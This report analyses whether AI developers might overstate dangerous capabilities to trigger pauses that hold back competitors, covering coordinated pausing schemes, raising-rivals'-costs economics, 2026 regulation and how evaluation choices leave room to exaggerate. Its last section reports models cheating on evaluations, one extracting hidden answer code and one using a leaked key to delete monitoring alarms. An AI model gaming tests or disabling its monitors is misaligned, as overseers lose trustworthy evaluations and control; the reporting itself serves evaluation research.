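# Strategic reporting of dangerous AI capabilities to restrict competitors

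## What is a threshold report, and how could it restrict a developer's rivals?

Strategic reporting of dangerous AI capabilities means announcing that an AI model has become dangerous, partly to trigger restrictions that will hold back competitors. It is a concern in AI governance because some proposals would slow or stop work at every company once one of them reports such a finding. The rationale is that if one firm's model can help someone make a biological weapon, a similar model at another firm probably can too, so stopping only the firm that found the danger would achieve little. But a rule that restricts every firm also gives the reporting firm some control over its competitors' schedules, which it may be tempted to use.

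This report concerns developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer or regulator requires extra precautions. For example, a company might set a cybersecurity threshold at the ability to break into well-defended networks without human help. A developer makes a *threshold report* when it tells a regulator, an auditor or the public that its model has reached, or may have reached, a threshold. The *leader* is the developer with the most capable model, and the *rival* is the developer closest behind it.

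### The tests behind a report

A threshold report is normally based on a dangerous capability evaluation. Testers give the model tasks that require the ability in question, such as finding a flaw in software or persuading someone to do something, and score the results. A model "fails" such an evaluation by doing well at the dangerous task. The score depends on *elicitation*, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and settings testers use to draw out the model's full ability. A model may fall short of the threshold with one set of tools and cross it with a better set, and both results would be correct.

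Developers can run these tests themselves, bring in an outside organisation, or divide the work. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes these options and gives early examples. Before it released GPT-4, OpenAI let ARC Evals, an outside testing group now called METR, examine the model, and Anthropic did the same with Claude and Claude 2. In both cases ARC Evals concluded that the versions it tested did not have the dangerous capabilities it was looking for, though the GPT-4 it tested differed from the one OpenAI deployed. A developer could also ask a competitor to check its work. The paper draws on a survey of 51 experts, in which scrutiny of one lab by another was among the least popular proposals, with a rating of 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2. A stronger check would be *independent replication*, in which a body that neither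 the developer nor its rivals control repeats the developer's test.

### Whom a report binds

Company safety policies bind only the company that adopts them. The first version of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, published in 2023, committed Anthropic to pause training and deployment of models that failed its own assessments, but its competitors could continue. A report under such a policy restricts only the developer that makes it, so if the developer slants the evidence at all, one would expect it to *under-report* by staying silent when the evidence shows that a model has reached the threshold.

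Other reports only inform a regulator, who may or may not act on them. The developer may hope the regulator will look at its rivals next, but it cannot count on that.

A threshold report can automatically restrict other developers only if there is a *trigger*, a rule that specifies what restriction follows from the report and whom it covers. A trigger may impose a *freeze*, which stops every covered developer at the level it has reached, or a *cap*, which stops everyone at the same capability level, so those behind may still catch up. It may let any developer proceed once it has specified protections in place (a *safeguard duty*), or make everyone wait a fixed time before using a new model for a stated purpose, such as building its successor (a *waiting period*). Once a trigger exists, a developer could benefit from *over-reporting*, which means claiming that a model has reached a threshold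 when the evidence does not support the claim. This would be an example of what economists call *raising rivals' costs*, the general strategy of profiting from a measure that burdens competitors more than oneself.

### The coordinated pausing scheme

Alaga and Schuett worked out a trigger of this sort in detail. In a survey of 51 experts, 98% agreed that leading labs should test for dangerous capabilities, and 93% thought that labs should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous ones. Researchers had written little about how such a pause would work or what other labs should do during it.

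Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of evaluations, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers receive notice of the failure, and they too pause similar models and hold back related research.
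4. The developer contains the failed model, investigates why it failed, and puts protections in place.
5. Work resumes when the models reach a safety threshold, which the authors suggest setting higher than the danger threshold that started the pause.

At step 3, one firm's failed test stops another firm's work if the other firm's models resemble the one that failed, even if nobody has tested them or found anything wrong with them. How closely they must resemble it is an open question. The paper mentions architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible measures of similarity and leaves the choice to later research. That choice would greatly affect competition. If similarity meant computing power above some level, a rival with a smaller model could go on training and close part of the gap, much as under a cap. If it meant architecture, which many frontier models largely share,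 the pause would be a freeze, because most developers would have to stop at their current level.

The investigation gives the reporting firm another way to delay its competitors. Most of the investigative work, especially containment, has to happen at that firm because its model is the one that failed, and the pause can last until somebody judges the work sufficient. Alaga and Schuett think a third party should probably oversee the work, and they suggest that the firm might bring in additional auditors to replicate the result. Who ends the pause depends on which of four versions of the scheme is in use.

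| Version | Who runs the tests | How other developers learn of a failure | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outside testers or both | From published results | Nobody; there is only public pressure and whistleblowing | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | From the developer | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
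| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | From the auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An auditor | From the regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing is close to how things stood in 2023, and Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of the other three. A pausing agreement is a contract, so a firm could break it and pay the penalty. An agreement among competitors to stop work may also breach antitrust law, which is one reason to route the commitments through a third party such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They find the mutual auditor particularly promising and near the best balance between desirability and feasibility. Eventually, they want the law to require a developer to notify a regulator of a failed evaluation at once, and the regulator to alert everyone else.

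For a leader inclined to exaggerate, the versions differ mainly in who controls the test. The authors object to voluntary pausing partly because a developer can run evaluations in a way that keeps its models below the danger threshold. A developer could also run them in a way that puts its models above it. With a mutual auditor or a legal duty, the leader would have to persuade an outside auditor to report the result it wanted. That is harder, though the auditor still relies on the developer for access to the model.

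### The authors' warning and their remedies

Alaga and Schuett recognized this danger. Under the heading "Maintaining market position", they write that developers ahead in capabilities might "dishonestly trigger pausing periods to delay the progress of their competitors". They give the warning one paragraph, without explaining when this would benefit a developer or giving an example of one doing it. The warning is also hard to reconcile with their claim that developers will want to avoid pauses, because pauses are costly, and will therefore invest in safety research and share what they learn. A firm that expects a pause to reduce its revenue and weaken its market position will try to prevent one, unless it expects to gain more from its competitors' delay than it loses from its own, in which case it may welcome the pause.

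The paper proposes two remedies. The first is for developers to conduct their evaluations transparently, including voluntary ones they design themselves, so that other researchers can see whether the tests serve a safety purpose. The second is whistleblowing schemes, which should make manipulation risky because rigging a pause would probably take several teams, and the leadership could hardly trust all of them to keep quiet.

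Both remedies help somewhat against an invented result. They do much less to stop management from releasing a true result at a convenient moment, because the test would survive any scrutiny and very few people need to be involved in choosing the timing. Transparency also conflicts with another of Alaga and Schuett's recommendations, which is to use private datasets and partly secret methods so that developers can't train models to pass the tests. That secrecy would also make it harder for outside researchers to catch a rigged test, unless some independent body has access to everything.

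Developers who lag behind might also want to trigger a pause, in order to catch up. The paper raises this possibility for a variation of the mutual-auditor version in which each developer picks its own auditor and a failed evaluation from any auditor pauses all developers. It does not explain how this would work. Part of the answer is presumably that auditors would apply different danger thresholds, a difficulty the paper concedes, so a weaker model could fail a test with a lower threshold. The lagging developer would also need a way to make progress during the pause. The paper describes one in another context, where it says developers might keep improving their algorithms during a pause and make a sudden jump when it ends.

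### False, exaggerated, timed and merely convenient reports

A developer accused of using a safety finding against its competitors could be accused of any of four acts, and evidence of one is often not evidence of another. Suppose a model reaches a threshold when it completes half of a set of simulated network break-ins, and a report that a model has reached it freezes the industry.

If a developer reports that its model completed half of the break-ins when it completed a fifth, the report is false. An independent replication with the same prompts and tools would probably expose the false figure.

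An exaggerated report is harder to identify than a false one. Suppose the model did complete half the tasks, but only with hints from staff or on networks with no working defences, and the developer announces that it can break into well-defended systems unaided. Every number in the report may be correct even though the results don't support the conclusion. To decide whether the report is exaggerated, people have to judge what the test showed, and competent people may disagree. False and exaggerated reports are both over-reporting. Besides harming competitors, repeated over-reporting may lead people to take a justified alarm less seriously, which Alaga and Schuett compare to the boy who cried wolf.

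In the third case, the developer has a sound result in March but withholds it until June, when a rival is about to begin a large training run. Replication would confirm the report because it is accurate, so only records of what the developer knew, and when, could show that it chose the date to gain an advantage. The delay is also a safety problem, since nobody outside the company knew of the danger for three months. A developer might also rush a test to report sooner, which is harder to object to.

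Lastly, a developer may report a sound result as soon as it has one, and the freeze may happen to help it. Regulators want developers to report this way. Since the reporting firm may benefit in all four cases, a regulator cannot tell from the benefit alone which one took place. A rule that penalised every report that helped the reporting firm would fall hardest on the leader, which is also the firm most likely to find a new dangerous capability first.

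### What the law attached to a report in December 2026

In December 2026, no EU, US federal, California or New York law required developers to stop work because a competitor had made a threshold report. The existing rules mostly required developers to disclose information.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 (Tam, 2026, *United States*). It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, 2025, *California SB 53 September 2025*). These developers must publish and follow a framework that defines their own capability thresholds. When they deploy a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the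 risks from internal use, normally every three months.

SB 53 has a separate channel for "critical safety incidents", which developers must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers actual harm, thefts of a model or losses of control that injure or kill someone, and certain cases in which a model deceives its own developer outside a test designed to provoke deception. A failed evaluation alone does not count. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made reasonably and in good faith. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports and may pass them on to other authorities, but the Act gives it no power to halt other developers.

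New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the final text in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). It closely follows California's law on frameworks, thresholds and false statements, but shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* counts the shorter deadline among the Act's marked departures from California's law. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act's one bar on development applies to large developers, which may not build, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the regulator's costs. A competitor's report cannot trigger this bar, because the bar depends on the developer's own filing and payment.

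At the federal level, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, creates a category of "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold for the category with the help of classified tests of cyber ability. Developers may ask the government whether a model qualifies, and may give it access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. Both steps are voluntary, and the order states that its provisions on frontier models authorise no mandatory licensing or preclearance. Reporting a covered model therefore triggers no restriction under the order, either on the developer that reports it or on its rivals. The government has restricted particular models by other means. For example, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports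 that a Commerce Department letter required export licences for two Anthropic models, but that measure applied to only one developer. Bills that would allow the suspension of dangerous systems had not become law by late November, according to Tam.

The European Union comes closest to having a power that could restrict a rival. Under Article 93 of its AI Act (European Commission, *Article 93*), the Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model reduce a risk if an evaluation under the Act has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level. It may also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. One developer's threshold report might well prompt the Commission to look at another developer's similar model. But the Commission would have to send that developer a separate request, and it could request mitigation only if an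 evaluation had given grounds for concern.

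## When does a leading developer gain from a freeze that binds it too?

The theory of raising rivals' costs, which addresses why firms support higher wages or stricter standards across their own industries, can help explain why a leading AI developer might want a freeze that stops its own work too. A freeze delays a firm's work more than it raises its expenses, but with a few changes the same reasoning gives fairly definite conditions under which a leader would gain.

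### How a firm profits from higher costs

Suppose a coal company sells 100 tonnes at $10 a tonne. Its average cost is $7, so it makes a profit of $300. The miners' union then wins an extra $1 an hour throughout the industry. The company is well mechanised and needs one hour of labour per tonne, so its average cost rises to $8. Its smaller competitors have fewer machines and need two hours per tonne, so their costs rise by $2. If the small mines' costs determine the market price, and buyers keep buying as much coal as before, the price rises to $12. The company now makes $4 a tonne instead of $3, and its profit rises from $300 to $400 even though it pays higher wages.

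The figures are invented, but the story resembles a real antitrust dispute. In *Wage Rates as a Barrier to Entry*, Williamson (1968) analysed the Pennington case, in which a large coal producer allegedly induced the union to drive up wages. He argued that an industry-wide wage contract raised costs more for small, labour-intensive mines than for large, capital-intensive ones.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) makes the general argument for a market with one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors that take the market price as given. The dominant firm serves whatever demand the fringe leaves over. When the fringe's costs rise, it supplies less at any given price, so the dominant firm can sell its old output for more. Its profit rises if, at that output, the price rises by more than its own average cost does. In the coal example, the price rises by $2 and the average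 cost by $1.

How much of the rivals' extra cost ends up in the price depends on the market. For small changes, Salop and Scheffman's condition amounts to this:

price rise = (rise in rivals' marginal cost) ÷ (1 + *d* ÷ [(1 − *m*) × *s*])

Here *d* is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, *s* is the percentage by which the rivals increase their supply when the price rises by 1%, and *m* is the dominant firm's market share. If buyers do not cut back, *d* is zero and the whole cost increase goes into the price, as in the coal example. If *d* is 0.5, *s* is 1 and the dominant firm has half the market, only half of the cost increase goes into the price. The wage increase would then have to raise the small mines' costs by about $4 a tonne to have the same effect.

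The test is sufficient but not necessary, because a firm that fails it at its present output might still profit by changing its output, as Scheffman and Higgins point out in *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs*.

Salop and Scheffman thought raising rivals' costs was a more credible strategy than predatory pricing, in which a firm sells cheaply to drive out its rivals and hopes to recover its losses later. A firm that raises its rivals' costs does not have to lose money at the start or have more cash than they do, and it gains even if they stay in business. They give the example of a mandatory product standard, which may keep rivals out at almost no cost to the firm behind it. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) shows that even a firm with no power over the market price can benefit. The effect on everyone else is harder to predict. In some versions of the model the price falls,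 and in others the rivals' profits rise too, which makes the conduct look more like collusion than an attack.

A measure that raises both firms' costs equally can still be profitable for one of them if it drives the other out of the market. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) studies costs that a firm pays regardless of how much it sells, such as many compliance costs. Suppose two firms each earn $16m a year before fixed costs of $10m, leaving $6m each, and either would earn $36m before fixed costs if it had the market to itself. One of them secures a regulation that raises both firms' fixed costs to $16m. Neither can make a profit while both remain, but if the other leaves, the survivor makes $20m. For this to work, the rival has to believe that the firm behind the regulation will stay. Hviid and Olczak argue that it should, because a firm that planned to leave would have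 had no reason to raise its own costs first.

A long freeze could have this effect on an AI developer that must pay its staff and data-centre bills for months without a new model to sell, and the leader would then gain more than a delay.

### When the measure is a regulation

Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, applied the theory to rules made by governments. A firm's gain is calculated the same way whether it raises its rivals' costs itself or persuades a regulator to do it, but the firms that stand to lose can lobby against the rule. In the paper's model, firms bid for or against a regulation, up to the full amount they would gain or lose, while consumers are too hard to organise to bid. A rule therefore passes if it increases the industry's total profits, regardless of its effect on customers.

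The model also suggests that a firm would rather obstruct a company that has not yet entered the market than an established competitor. An established competitor will spend heavily to defend its profits. A potential entrant has less to lose, and keeping it out holds up the price just as well, which makes it a "better buy" in the paper's terms. A freeze works somewhat like this if it lets developers keep selling their existing models while blocking the ones their rivals are still building. But some of those rivals, such as Google and Meta, could afford to fight a freeze no matter how little their next models had earned so far.

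Salop and colleagues show that regulation can also benefit every group of producers if it raises the cost of the last units produced, which tends to set the price, by more than it raises average costs. Small competing firms can even gain from a rule that raises only their own costs, because it makes them restrict output, which they could not have agreed to do among themselves.

A rule that enriches a firm is not necessarily bad for the public. Salop and colleagues stress that the same regulation may correct a real market failure and raise some producers' profits. They propose using the theory mainly to rule out explanations. If a regulation could not plausibly have raised rivals' costs, a wish to raise them does not explain it. Showing that it could have raised them does not settle whether that was the motive.

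The economist Bruce Yandle gave this mixture of motives its best-known name in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they object to drinking, and this provides the public reason for the laws. Bootleggers support the same laws because they profit from selling illegal drink while the legal sellers are shut. Yandle came to the idea after joining the US Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976, where he reviewed proposed regulations. He had expected to teach regulators some economics, but many of them knew quite a lot, and people in the regulated industries sometimes worried that he would succeed in removing costly rules.

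Yandle also explains that regulators often choose simple rules that apply to everyone because such rules are easier to enforce, leave fewer decisions to get wrong, and look fair. An industry-wide freeze would appeal to regulators for the same reasons, and it is also the restriction that best preserves the leader's advantage.

In AI, the Baptists would be the people who want a freeze because they fear a catastrophe, and a leading developer that profited from the freeze would be a bootlegger. One company could easily be both. The analogy doesn't show whether the freeze is justified, since closing the bars may reduce drunkenness even if bootleggers make money from it. Yandle called his own theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999).

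Looking back after two decades, Scheffman and Higgins found few credible cases in which raising rivals' costs had seriously harmed competition, except where a firm used the government to do it. They thought antitrust authorities should give those cases more attention. In other cases they saw many false alarms, because ordinary competition also hurts rivals, who then complain.

Scheffman recalls working on a federal case in which the big oil companies were accused of squeezing independent petrol sellers. The companies' documents were full of worries about the independents and hints about shutting them out. Yet the independents were growing, largely because the big companies were selling them more fuel. Investigators would likewise need to check a developer's emails about slowing its competitors against what happened to those competitors.

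### From costs to time

A freeze affects an AI developer mainly by holding it in its present position for longer. Suppose a freeze lasts *T* months, the leader may go on selling its current model, and everyone picks up afterwards exactly where they stopped. The leader then has *T* extra months at today's profit, and everything it expected to happen later happens *T* months late. If it plans over a fixed period, the last *T* months of its old plan fall outside that period. So

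gain = *T* × (today's monthly profit − average monthly profit expected in the last *T* months of the period)

This replaces Salop and Scheffman's comparison of price and average cost. The extra months in the lead correspond to the higher price, and the lost months at the end correspond to the higher cost.

The table covers an invented case with a planning period of 24 months. The leader has just released a model at a new level of capability and earns $3bn a month while no rival has matched it. Its rival will reach the same level after four months, and from then on the leader will earn $1bn a month. The first two rows show the leader's profit with and without a six-month freeze that starts at once. The other two assume that, without a freeze, the leader would release a successor model worth $4bn a month in the final six months.

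| | Months alone, at $3bn | Months alongside the rival, at $1bn | Months with the successor, at $4bn | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 4 | 20 | 0 | $32bn |
| Six-month freeze | 10 | 14 | 0 | $44bn |
| No report, successor on its way | 4 | 14 | 6 | $50bn |
| Six-month freeze, successor delayed | 10 | 14 | 0 | $44bn |

Without a successor, the six-month freeze earns the leader $12bn, because the leader makes $3bn a month now and would make only $1bn a month at the end of the period. With a successor coming, the same freeze costs it $6bn. The leader breaks even if it expects to make $3bn a month at the end of the period, the same as now. It therefore gains from a freeze when its earnings are at their peak and tougher competition is ahead.

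The rival loses less than the leader gains. If the rival earns $1bn a month once it reaches the new level, the freeze reduces its profit at that level from $20bn to $14bn. The two companies together are $6bn better off, so the leader would win the contest for the freeze under the bidding rule of Salop and colleagues. Their customers would wait longer for a competing model, in return for whatever safety the freeze provided.

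The formula does not include the length of the lead. If the rival were only one month behind, the leader would make $26bn without a freeze and $38bn with one, again a gain of $12bn. But the freeze has to begin before the rival arrives. If it began in month five, it would add six months at $1bn and remove six months at $1bn, and the leader would gain nothing. A leader with a short lead would therefore have a strong reason to report quickly and to prefer a trigger that acted on its report immediately.

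The result depends heavily on the planning period, because the calculation ignores everything after month 24 and a freeze only delays the successor by six months. Another method is to count all later profits but discount them for delay. An immediate freeze then benefits the leader if its monthly profit is greater than its monthly discount rate multiplied by what the company would be worth without the freeze. At a discount rate of 1% a month, a leader earning $3bn a month gains if that value is less than $300bn.

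The leader in the example would easily pass this test if it earned $1bn a month forever after the rival arrived, since it would be worth about $108bn and the freeze would add about $11bn. But $300bn is only a little over eight times the leader's current annual profit, and investors usually value a company they expect to grow quickly at a higher multiple. If they are right about the growth, a freeze that postpones all of it will generally cost the company more than it gains from the extra months in the lead.

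Two adjustments could change that result. First, the relevant profit is what the leader would make during the freeze, which might be higher than its present profit if it could stop paying for large training runs, or lower if it had committed to computing contracts it could not use. Second, a company's managers may plan over a shorter period than its shareholders, for example if they need to raise money or sell shares within two years, and so might value a good year now more than a better one later.

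### When the gain disappears

A freeze does not help the leader unless it covers the developer that would catch up first. If that rival can continue, the leader in the example is still alone for four months and makes $32bn, or less if the rival overtakes it during the freeze. For an American leader, Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are such rivals. A freeze under US law could not stop them from training new models, although the government might keep those models out of the American market.

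The closest competitors of an American leader have usually been other American companies, which such a freeze would also cover. Foreign developers would then reduce the leader's gain but not eliminate it. Suppose the nearest American rival is four months behind and the nearest Chinese developer is seven months behind. A six-month freeze delays the American rival until month ten, but the Chinese developer still arrives in month seven. The leader therefore gets three extra months alone, worth $6bn, instead of six months worth $12bn. The Chinese developer may also have overtaken the leader by the time the freeze ends.

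Rivals bound by the freeze can still narrow the gap if the freeze allows other useful work, such as improving their algorithms. In the example, each month by which the rival narrows the gap reduces the leader's gain by $2bn. Google seems well placed to do this, since it has a large research staff and designs its own AI chips. So does any developer with a big data centre due to open during the freeze, because it would resume with more computing power than it had when it stopped. The leader can use the time as well, so the rival narrows the gap only if it makes better use of it.

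The leader's own prospects may be worth more than its lead, as in the example with the successor. This condition probably fits OpenAI and Anthropic best, because their investors are paying largely for future growth. It would fit less well if either company came to expect that its next model would be only a modest improvement or that competitors would copy it quickly. Outsiders would find such a belief hard to observe, but a regulator might look at whether a company that had just made a threshold report was still ordering chips and hiring researchers for the next model.

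Customers and investors may also react badly to the report. In the example, the leader would still gain from reporting unless the bad publicity cost it more than $12bn, or about 27% of the $44bn profit it makes with the freeze. A developer that sells mainly to banks or hospitals might lose that much if those customers decided its model was too dangerous to use. Anthropic has built its reputation on caution and might lose less. Customers who hear that a model can break into secure networks also learn that it is very capable, so the publicity might even help some developers.

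All these figures apply only if the leader can keep selling the model it has reported. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, it would have to restrict access to that model, so each month of the pause would be worth only what the leader's older products could earn.

Hviid and Olczak's model suggests another reason why a strong leader might not seek a freeze. In one version, one firm chooses its output first and its rival responds. The first firm earns more than it would if both chose at the same time, even with the rival still in the market, so it will accept less of a rise in its own costs to drive the rival out. An AI developer that would keep most of its customers after a competitor caught up is in a similar position. If the competitor's arrival would cut the leader's income only from $3bn to $2.5bn a month, a six-month freeze would protect $3bn of income.

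### How long leads last

Leads in AI have ranged from about a year to a few weeks. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic and Google took about a year to release models widely regarded as its equals. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and DeepSeek released a comparable model the following January. In 2026 the top position in published tests has changed hands several times, at intervals of months or less.

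These dates are only a rough guide to the commercial lead that matters here, the time during which a developer earns more because nobody else can offer an equivalent product. That time can be longer than the lead on a test, because customers take a while to switch. It can be close to zero if most customers don't need the extra ability, or if they wait a few weeks for a cheaper version from someone else.

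Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, warn in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) against assuming that a company benefits from being first. A leader may secure scarce talent, data and hardware, and its users may find it costly to switch. But a later entrant can learn from the leader's research and knows more about what customers and regulators want. Some studies of other industries have concluded that the advantages of entering later often outweigh those of being first. If that is true of AI, the difference between a leader's profit today and its later profit would be small, and so would its gain from a freeze.

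Short leads weaken the case for a strategic report in two other ways. First, a freeze takes time to impose. If an auditor needs six weeks to check a threshold report and the rival is a month behind, the leader will have lost its lead before the freeze begins. Second, if companies regularly overtake one another, a leader that falls behind can expect to be ahead again soon. Its profit at the end of the planning period may then be as high as it is today, in which case it gains nothing from a freeze.

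### A restriction that every developer might want

In the cases so far, the leader gains at its rival's expense, but a restriction can sometimes leave all the firms it covers better off. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this can happen in a model with two companies. One creates a general-purpose AI model, and the other adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. Each can spend money to make the product safer, customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

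In a simple case of the model, each unit of safety brings in $2m, the companies split the revenue equally, and each pays a cost in millions equal to the square of the safety it adds. Each company bears the full cost of its own work but receives only half of the benefit, so it does too little. Without a law, each adds half a unit and makes $0.75m. If the law requires the creator to add one unit and the finished product to have two, the product is twice as safe and each company makes $1m. Each was willing to do more if it could rely on the other to do the same, and the law provides that assurance.

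A weak rule on one company alone can do harm. If the law only requires the finished product to have 0.9 units of safety, the creator can add no safety and leave the specialist to meet the requirement. The creator's profit rises to $0.9m, the specialist's falls to $0.09m, and the product is slightly less safe than it was with no law.

The companies that Laufer and colleagues study are partners who share the income from one product, so the result does not show that competing developers would all gain from a freeze. Competing developers may have a similar problem, however. Askell and colleagues describe safety as a collective action problem, in which each company would prefer to take more care if the others did too, but none wants to fall behind by being careful alone. A freeze could solve this. A leader that wanted six months to test its model properly but feared that a rival would overtake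 it meanwhile might welcome a freeze, even if it expected no extra money from it.

That makes it harder to infer a leader's motive from its position. Askell and colleagues note that AI development may be a perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead with no finishing line. The larger the leader's advantage in such a race, the less reason it has to sacrifice safety for speed. A leader with a comfortable margin could therefore pause on its own and would have less need of a freeze for safety. A leader with a rival close behind could not safely pause alone, and it would also be about to lose its most profitable months, so it would have both an honest and a selfish reason to want a freeze.

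## How much room is there to overstate a dangerous capability?

A leading developer that wants a freeze still needs a finding to trigger it. Test results limit what the developer can plausibly claim, but they leave considerable room for overstatement. The developer makes a series of choices between the first test and the public announcement, and honest testers could disagree about most of them.

OpenAI has published much of its procedure for assessing dangerous capabilities. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each automated test, OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. Staff report the results to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or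 ask for more evidence, such as a laboratory study. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. A high score isn't enough to establish that a model has crossed a threshold, because the framework also calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

### Tasks and attempts

In February 2026 OpenAI reported that its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex had completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, or 80%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) shows how much that figure depends on the choice of scenarios. The model completed ten of the eleven scenarios from earlier rounds of testing (91%), but only two of the four new ones. Irregular, an outside security company, gave the model a different set of multi-stage attacks, and it completed none of them.

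When OpenAI replaced its set of hacking puzzles in 2025, models scored roughly 30–50% lower on the new set, according to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). OpenAI retested two older models on the new puzzles so that readers could compare scores. If a developer switched to easier puzzles without retesting older models, its new model would seem to have improved more than it had.

The number of attempts matters too. In the network simulations, OpenAI counts a scenario as completed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, so a model that succeeds one time in ten would pass about 81% of the time. This is a sensible way to look for danger, because an attacker can often try again. But someone who read only that the model "completes 80% of simulated attacks" might think it is much more reliable than it was in the tests.

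### Elicitation

The best measurement of how much elicitation matters comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The test does not measure dangerous capabilities. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the test, published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day.

The main difference was the harness, the software that presents each game to the model and stores what it has done so far. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and compresses long histories. Astra scored 96.7% with that harness even with its reasoning setting at "none", compared with 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness, depending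 on the reasoning setting.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once it could keep its reasoning and summarise old moves instead of losing them. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it tests every company's model under the same conditions. The more generous harness is usually the right one for judging whether a model has reached a capability threshold, because a determined attacker would use the best tools available. OpenAI instructs its testers to do the same in its framework.

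A developer could exaggerate a capability by comparing scores from different harnesses. OpenAI put the 99.9% near the top of its launch announcement, and the figure then circulated beside the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the standard harness. TNW, a technology news site, admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had published the comparison without noting that the harnesses differed. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain. But if the real gain were modest, a threshold report that mixed harnesses could make it look like an emergency even though both figures were accurate.

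### Refusals and cheating

Developers normally test for dangerous abilities with safeguards off, to find out what someone could get from the model after stealing it or getting around its protections. For biology, OpenAI also counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. On one biology test, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused to answer or gave a deliberately safe answer on 30% of the questions, so counting those answers as right instead of wrong adds 30 percentage points to its score. This guards against underestimating the model, but the score is for a version that ordinary customers never use. A threshold report that left this out would exaggerate the danger from the product on sale.

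Cheating is harder to score. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated these attempts.

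| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The middle estimate is so uncertain because METR had few long tasks, and excluding the cheating attempts left it with no data for several of them. Only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to the news site The Decoder. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing models.

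A developer could have announced a time horizon of 270 hours and pointed to an independent tester's data. METR's published caveats would have made that embarrassing, but METR was not completely free to publish them, because it worked under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says that this review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

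In a hacking test, cheating may be evidence of danger. During one of OpenAI's network simulations, GPT-5.3-Codex set off so many alarms that the test stopped it from finishing. It then found a key that OpenAI had accidentally left in a log, used it to get into the monitoring system, deleted the alarms and completed the attack. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model failed the scenario, and the published score counts it as a failure. Counting the earlier success would have raised the score to 13 out of 15, or 87%. One could reasonably argue for counting it, since real intruders also look for keys left exposed by mistake.

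### The wording and the date

After a model is tested, somebody has to decide whether its scores show the ability that the threshold describes. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The wording gives no number for "many" and no measure of "hardened". Other companies have the same difficulty. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the company's thresholds, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

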